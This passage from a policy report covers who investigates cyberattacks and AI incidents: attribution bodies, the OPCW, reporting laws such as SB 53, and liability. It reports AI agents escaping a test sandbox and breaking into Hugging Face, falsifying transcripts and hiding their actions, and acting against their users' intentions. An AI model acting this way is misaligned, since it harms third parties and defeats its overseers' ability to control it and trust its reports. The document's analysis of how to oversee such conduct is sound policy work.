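States can also agree to a one-off inquiry, which the UN Charter lists among the means of settling disputes. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, believing that Japanese torpedo boats were among them. Britain and Russia appointed a commission of five admirals, one British, one Russian and three from other countries. It found that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation. The method worked because neither side wanted a war over the incident and each had an officer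 on the commission. A state accused of a cyberattack would need similar reasons to let investigators examine its servers.

### Proposals for an attribution body

Companies and researchers have repeatedly proposed a standing organisation to investigate major attacks. In 2016 Microsoft suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would have worked alongside companies, academics and civil society. Microsoft later revised the plan to leave governments out, according to a reader's comment on an article by the Internet Governance Project, a research group.

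In a 2017 study funded by Microsoft, the American research organisation RAND proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Its members would be technical experts from universities and technology companies, and specialists in law and policy. They would choose cases by a published process, investigate whole campaigns, and leave punishment to others. RAND excluded states because they often cannot share their evidence, make accusations for political reasons, and would steer the consortium away from their own operations.

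*Cyberattack Attribution*, by Collins, Evans and colleagues at the University of Washington, proposes a similar plan that would cost member companies an estimated $40 million in the first year and $30 million a year after that. Experts would investigate, a separate committee would review the finding on request, and the companies would need a supermajority to publish it.

The Swiss-based foundation ICT4Peace proposed a peer-review network whose members would check one another's attributions, much as scientists review papers before publication. The network would not require a new investigating agency, since a government or company would still do the original work.

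| Proposal | Access to evidence | Independence | Acceptance by the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's original agency | Good if governments share intelligence | Weak, because suspects would help run it | Possible, since the accused might have a seat |
| RAND's consortium | Company data, but no search powers | Strong against states, weaker against companies | Doubtful, especially if most members are Western |
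| University of Washington body | Company data and volunteered material | Companies pay and vote | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Peer review | Whatever the first investigator shares | Depends on who reviews | Not needed for a review, but needed for a settlement |

Gathering evidence is the hardest task for an attribution body without government members. The FBI's WannaCry case relied on search warrants and formal requests to other countries, which a private consortium could not have issued. Another reader of the Internet Governance Project's account objected that attribution needs penalties for lying and the legal power to force disclosure. Collins and colleagues propose collecting some government material as "tearlines", summaries that intelligence agencies write to share information without exposing a source, though the agencies still choose what to include.

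Private ownership also creates conflicts of interest. A company with customers in the accused country could lose business by voting to publish a report, and a company whose flawed product let the attackers in might prefer that the report focus on the attackers rather than the product. Collins and colleagues expected difficulties that included earning public trust and sharing information with China and Russia.

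Peer review could start soonest. It suits cases where outsiders can repeat the main test, as with the forged header in Olympic Destroyer. When the evidence is secret, reviewers would depend on the accuser, as METR depended on OpenAI, but they could at least publish a list of what the accuser refused to show them.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an example of an international body that can name a culprit over the culprit's objections. Its inspectors originally established only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon in Syria. A joint body with the UN identified perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW that job, and it set up the Investigation and Identification Team.

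The team asks whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible. This is a lower standard than a court would use to convict, and the team does not decide criminal guilt. Syria's government refused to let it in, so it worked from witnesses, samples, flight records, satellite images and munition fragments. By February 2024 it had published four reports, blaming the Syrian air force in three and Islamic State in one. The member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

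The team's evidence is surprisingly strong given that it was shut out of Syria. One reason is that Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, so chemists could compare the sarin from an attack with Syria's own ingredients. Cyberattack investigators have archives of captured malware, but no treaty requires a state to hand over its source code.

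Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but the team could continue because the OPCW's members can decide by vote. The Global Mechanism cannot create such a team if any member objects, although states could try to create one through a vote in the General Assembly.

They would also have to agree on what the team should investigate. The Convention bans chemical weapons outright, but no treaty bans spying by computer, and most capable states do it. Dany Efrony, another speaker at Kenny's workshop, argued that the great powers resist bodies that can make attributions because they want to keep their advantages. He pointed to the nuclear test ban treaty, whose organisation runs its own scientific monitoring. China and the United States have never ratified it, and it is not in force. Kenny warned that an OPCW-style body without the key states might become "the face of political attributions made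 by Western states".

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a national body with members from government and the security industry, to study major incidents and publish lessons. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's strongest work was its 2024 report on a 2023 intrusion in which hackers it linked to China read the email of senior American officials. The board called the intrusion preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft had said publicly how the hackers probably got the key that let them in. After the board pressed it, the company corrected that account and acknowledged that it had not found evidence to support it. The board had access to Microsoft's staff, so it could expose a weak claim that readers of the original statement could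 not have tested.

The board was much less independent of its own government. In January 2025, the department dismissed all its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon's attacks on American telephone companies. It had not replaced them by the end of that year, so the board had nobody to conduct reviews. Even with all its members, the board could not have settled a dispute with China, which had no say in choosing them and no reason to accept their findings.

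## Who investigates and judges AI incidents

The company that ran the agents in an AI incident usually has a known address and a government that can order it to hand over records, which should make the incident easier to judge than a dispute between states. But after the Hugging Face break-in, more than eleven weeks passed before any authority is known to have issued such an order. Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from companies that volunteered it or from outsiders who investigated.

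### What developers must report

| Law | Deadline | Who can obtain records | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The attorney general, under general investigative powers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The attorney general, under general investigative powers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
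| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission, which can also evaluate the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury;
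- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The first three categories clearly did not apply, since the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a closer call, because METR reported sixteen days after the hearing that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, and ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But the state would still have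 had to find a materially greater catastrophic risk. The office held to its position, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Lawmakers narrowed the bill with amendments that limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The office has no power under SB 53 to demand records or send investigators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

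New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill that would have covered events with only a potential for serious harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face may fall below New York's threshold too.

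Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, which also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but annual audits are a slow way to investigate a specific incident, such as an agent breaking into a server.

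*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research group GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear that the AI Act required it to. A "serious incident" under the Act involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights, and copying benchmark files fits none of these well. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they are put on the market, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on such a prototype.

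*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that regulators should interpret the Act according to its purpose, so that similar incidents don't go unreported. It also cites a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for distributing software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It adds that EU regulators may share what they learn with American regulators.

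The Commission has stronger powers than the American states do. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and seek access to a model's source code, although the Act's provisions on these powers do not mention searching a developer's offices. It could not use fines to enforce these powers until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. GovAI points out that the Act does not require an independent investigation, so a company can meet its reporting duty with its own account of what happened.

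Deadlines also start only when the developer finds the incident. Anthropic did not detect its model's July tip to the Philadelphia police until late September, and the police heard about it in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the gap between detection and notice. A company that searches its records less often therefore gets more time to report, unless the law also requires it to search them.

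### Who has investigated so far

| Investigator | Subject | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own agents | Ownership of the records |
| METR and Redwood Research | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's consent |
| UK AI Security Institute | The attack on an open-source project in its own test | It ran the test |
| Von Arx and colleagues, and volunteers | Agents on public websites | None |
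| Attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa | The Hugging Face attack | A request for information |
| California's attorney general | OpenAI's incidents | A subpoena |
| Federal Trade Commission | Several AI companies | Federal consumer protection law |

The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to make them cooperate. It could investigate the attack on the open-source project because it had run the test itself, which meant it was also judging its own decision to leave internet access on.

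According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR says a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. Investigators might also retrain a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. In the Hugging Face case, METR got transcripts but could not run the prototype. Its earlier survey of four companies found 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so the demand for such investigations could be large.

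California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later used compulsory powers, serving OpenAI with a subpoena around 1 October about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. Singh also reported the federal inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. Members of Congress had already asked the company for key records, "to little avail" according to Mission Local.

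A company that ignores a subpoena can end up in court, so Bonta may get records that METR could not. But his office is looking for violations of the law and need not publish what it learns. A prosecutor may also stop once there is enough evidence for a case, even if engineers still don't know what in training produced the behaviour.

### Proposals for an independent investigator

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. They argued that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. Their plan, summarised in Common Dreams' *Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency Amid Rogue AI Breakouts*, would open investigations only on clear triggers, limit them to the incident, protect certain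 confidential information by law, and put one agency in the lead so that companies did not face several inquiries at once.

Some proposals for investigating AI incidents are modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. Operators must preserve the wreckage and records, and the board can issue subpoenas. It lets the airline and manufacturer contribute technical staff, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or change the rules, and federal law bars claimants from using its reports in lawsuits for damages.

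Aviation's practice of preserving evidence would transfer well to AI incidents, since transcripts and logs serve much the same purpose as flight recorders. Including the company's engineers in the investigation is riskier, because an AI developer may be the only party able to search its own records, while an airline cannot easily alter a recorder that investigators already hold.

Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would have subpoena power, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked, as well as a duty to publish its findings and a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. It would investigate major incidents involving federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly those supporting critical infrastructure. Hugging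 Face belongs to neither of the groups the bill emphasises, so the board might never have investigated the case that prompted much of this debate. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, on a proposal with support from both parties.

GovAI's brief focuses on what happens before an investigation begins. It recommends reporting rules that cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, more reliable attribution of agents, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Companies that report early and candidly would get some legal protection, and regulators would check that they had made the repairs they promised.

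The Hugging Face timeline shows how much difference such rules could make. If the network scanning that OpenAI noticed on 27 June had counted as a near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, one day after they did. Either deadline would have started running only if OpenAI had recognised the event as reportable, and the on-call staff had advised that the test need not stop. A rule would therefore have to list concrete triggers, such as an agent scanning a network without permission, instead of relying on the company to judge how serious an event is.

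Other bills in Congress combine reporting with stricter controls. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require large developers to be able to shut their models down and to report serious incidents. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) adds that companies would have to preserve forensic records. A bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner. The pair's earlier, much longer draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported. If Congress revived that clause without adding a federal reporting duty, the country could get fewer incident reports than it does now.

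The industry prefers that companies share information. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which calls for promptly notifying "the right sets of actors". Developers can use such channels to warn one another of a common flaw within hours, much faster than a public inquiry could. But victims and the public have no right to see the information shared.

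### The White House process

President Trump announced the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of advisers with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), on 4 October 2026. Days later the group said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for reporting them.

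CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. IBTimes UK reported afterwards that the administration had still not announced a mandatory requirement. The agencies' October guidance on incident readiness is voluntary, and so is the accord that AI company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September.

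The task force has meanwhile moved from threats toward incentives. The Egyptian outlet Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reported that it urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with the aim of getting AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack overwhelmed. Relief as Geller describes it would protect a victim such as Hugging Face, but if it also covered developers, it could protect OpenAI too.

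### Confidentiality, cost and political control

According to Hoefer, the main obstacle to candid reports is that they can be used against the companies that write them. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. If a company expects its report to be used in court, its lawyers will write it, and it will be less candid.

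Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats whether reports go to a regulator or another body as one of the main design decisions. But anonymity is harder to provide for AI, because only a few companies run agents on the scale of the July attack and readers could often guess which one a report described.

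A law could stop claimants from using what a company wrote for investigators and still let them demand the original logs. Trade secrets need a different rule, because investigators would have to see how a model was trained in order to explain its behaviour. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and Arnold and Llerena's proposal would let Congress give similar protection. An investigating agency would also have to protect what it collected from hackers, who have recently broken into systems used by the CIA and the FBI.

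Objectors also worry about cost, which depends heavily on the threshold for investigation. METR expects a full investigation of one incident to take weeks or months. The NTSB has about 400 staff and spends around $140 million a year. A board that fully investigated every near miss would soon fall behind, so a sensible scheme would collect short reports on many incidents and investigate very few of them.

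Penalties can be far too small or far too large for a company's revenue. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion. Penalties under the AI Kill Switch Act could reach $20 million a day, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. At that rate, a company that just met the bill's $500 million revenue threshold could owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days.

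The objection about political control is harder to answer. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. A president who favours one AI company could then decide which incidents the investigators pursue. The NTSB is also vulnerable, since Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The president would appoint the members of Markey's board, with Senate confirmation, and on Gadinis's reading could also remove them.

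Gadinis would rely instead on written standards and independent auditors, as accounting does. International accounting standards began in 1973 with a body that the profession ran. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who had given up their firms, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. California has already begun to take this approach with AI. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two September laws that set up a framework for AI audits and a registry of auditors.

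Accounting also shows the limits of this approach. American auditors largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after which Congress created a board with legal power to inspect them. Auditors work from an existing standard, but an incident like the July attack often reveals something the standard missed. Standards and audits work well for checking routine precautions, but they would not replace an investigator who can demand the transcripts after an attack.

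Spreading the power to investigate across several governments would reduce the political risk, because the White House cannot dismiss California's attorney general or the European Commission, though investigators would duplicate some work. Laws requiring that records be preserved would also help, because a later administration could reopen a case that an earlier one had dropped.

### Blaming the model or the company

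Identifying the model that acted does not settle who is responsible. When OpenAI disclosed its role, it said its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that describing the agent as acting on its own deflects criticism from the company. He argued that people had chosen to turn off the safeguards and that the AI had followed the instructions in its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University put more emphasis on the model's role, saying it had apparently carried out the hack "all by itself".

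Cools went too far in saying that the AI simply followed instructions. The prompt called for complex attack paths within a test, but nobody is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and METR later found that some had hidden what they were doing. His main point still holds, because OpenAI reduced the models' usual refusals, ran them in a sandbox they could escape, and let the tests resume on 7 July, days after somebody gained administrator control of its package server. An agent can act with great autonomy because people were careless about what it could reach. Words like "rogue" or "breakout" describe the agent's conduct and leave out these decisions.

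The federal definition of a control incident could encourage the same mistake. Its test of whether an action was "uninstructed" sensibly separates an agent's own choices from an outsider's prompt injection. But an incident meets the definition whether its operator took every precaution or ignored warnings, so a company's report of an "uninstructed" action doesn't show whether the company was careful.

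Courts cannot fine or imprison a model, so they have to find a person or company to hold responsible, and existing laws fit AI incidents unevenly. The News International reports that legal experts warn lawmakers did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The main American hacking statute generally requires intentional access without permission, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Product liability usually concerns products that a company has sold or distributed, but Hugging Face was not attacked by a product it had bought, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased prototype.

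Negligence fits better, because the claimant has to show only that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Much would depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. It called the attack "unprecedented", which helps its defence, but its records from 26 May, 27 June and 4 July weaken that defence because each describes a warning that came before the break-in. A claimant who had only OpenAI's first public statement would not have known about these warnings.

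Some courts might go further and hold companies liable without proof of carelessness. In much of American law, the keeper of a wild animal must pay for the harm it does after escaping, no matter how secure the cage was. If judges treated highly capable AI agents the same way, a company that stressed how independently its agents had acted would strengthen the case against itself. No court has settled whether this rule applies to AI agents.

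Responsibility can also fall on several parties. In the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, so a court might divide the blame between Anthropic and the partner. Companies that only use AI may also face legal risk. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programmes of businesses that build or use AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises limits on what a system may do without approval, continuing monitoring and independent testing.

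Bonta has taken the broadest position. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), he says developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, during testing as well as after release. He would have to establish in court that California law already imposes so broad a duty.

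An investigator modelled on the NTSB would explain the cause of an incident without assigning fault, and claimants could not use its reports to win damages. Claimants would still need the transcripts, alerts and staff messages, so a duty to preserve those records matters as much to a lawsuit as to a safety inquiry.
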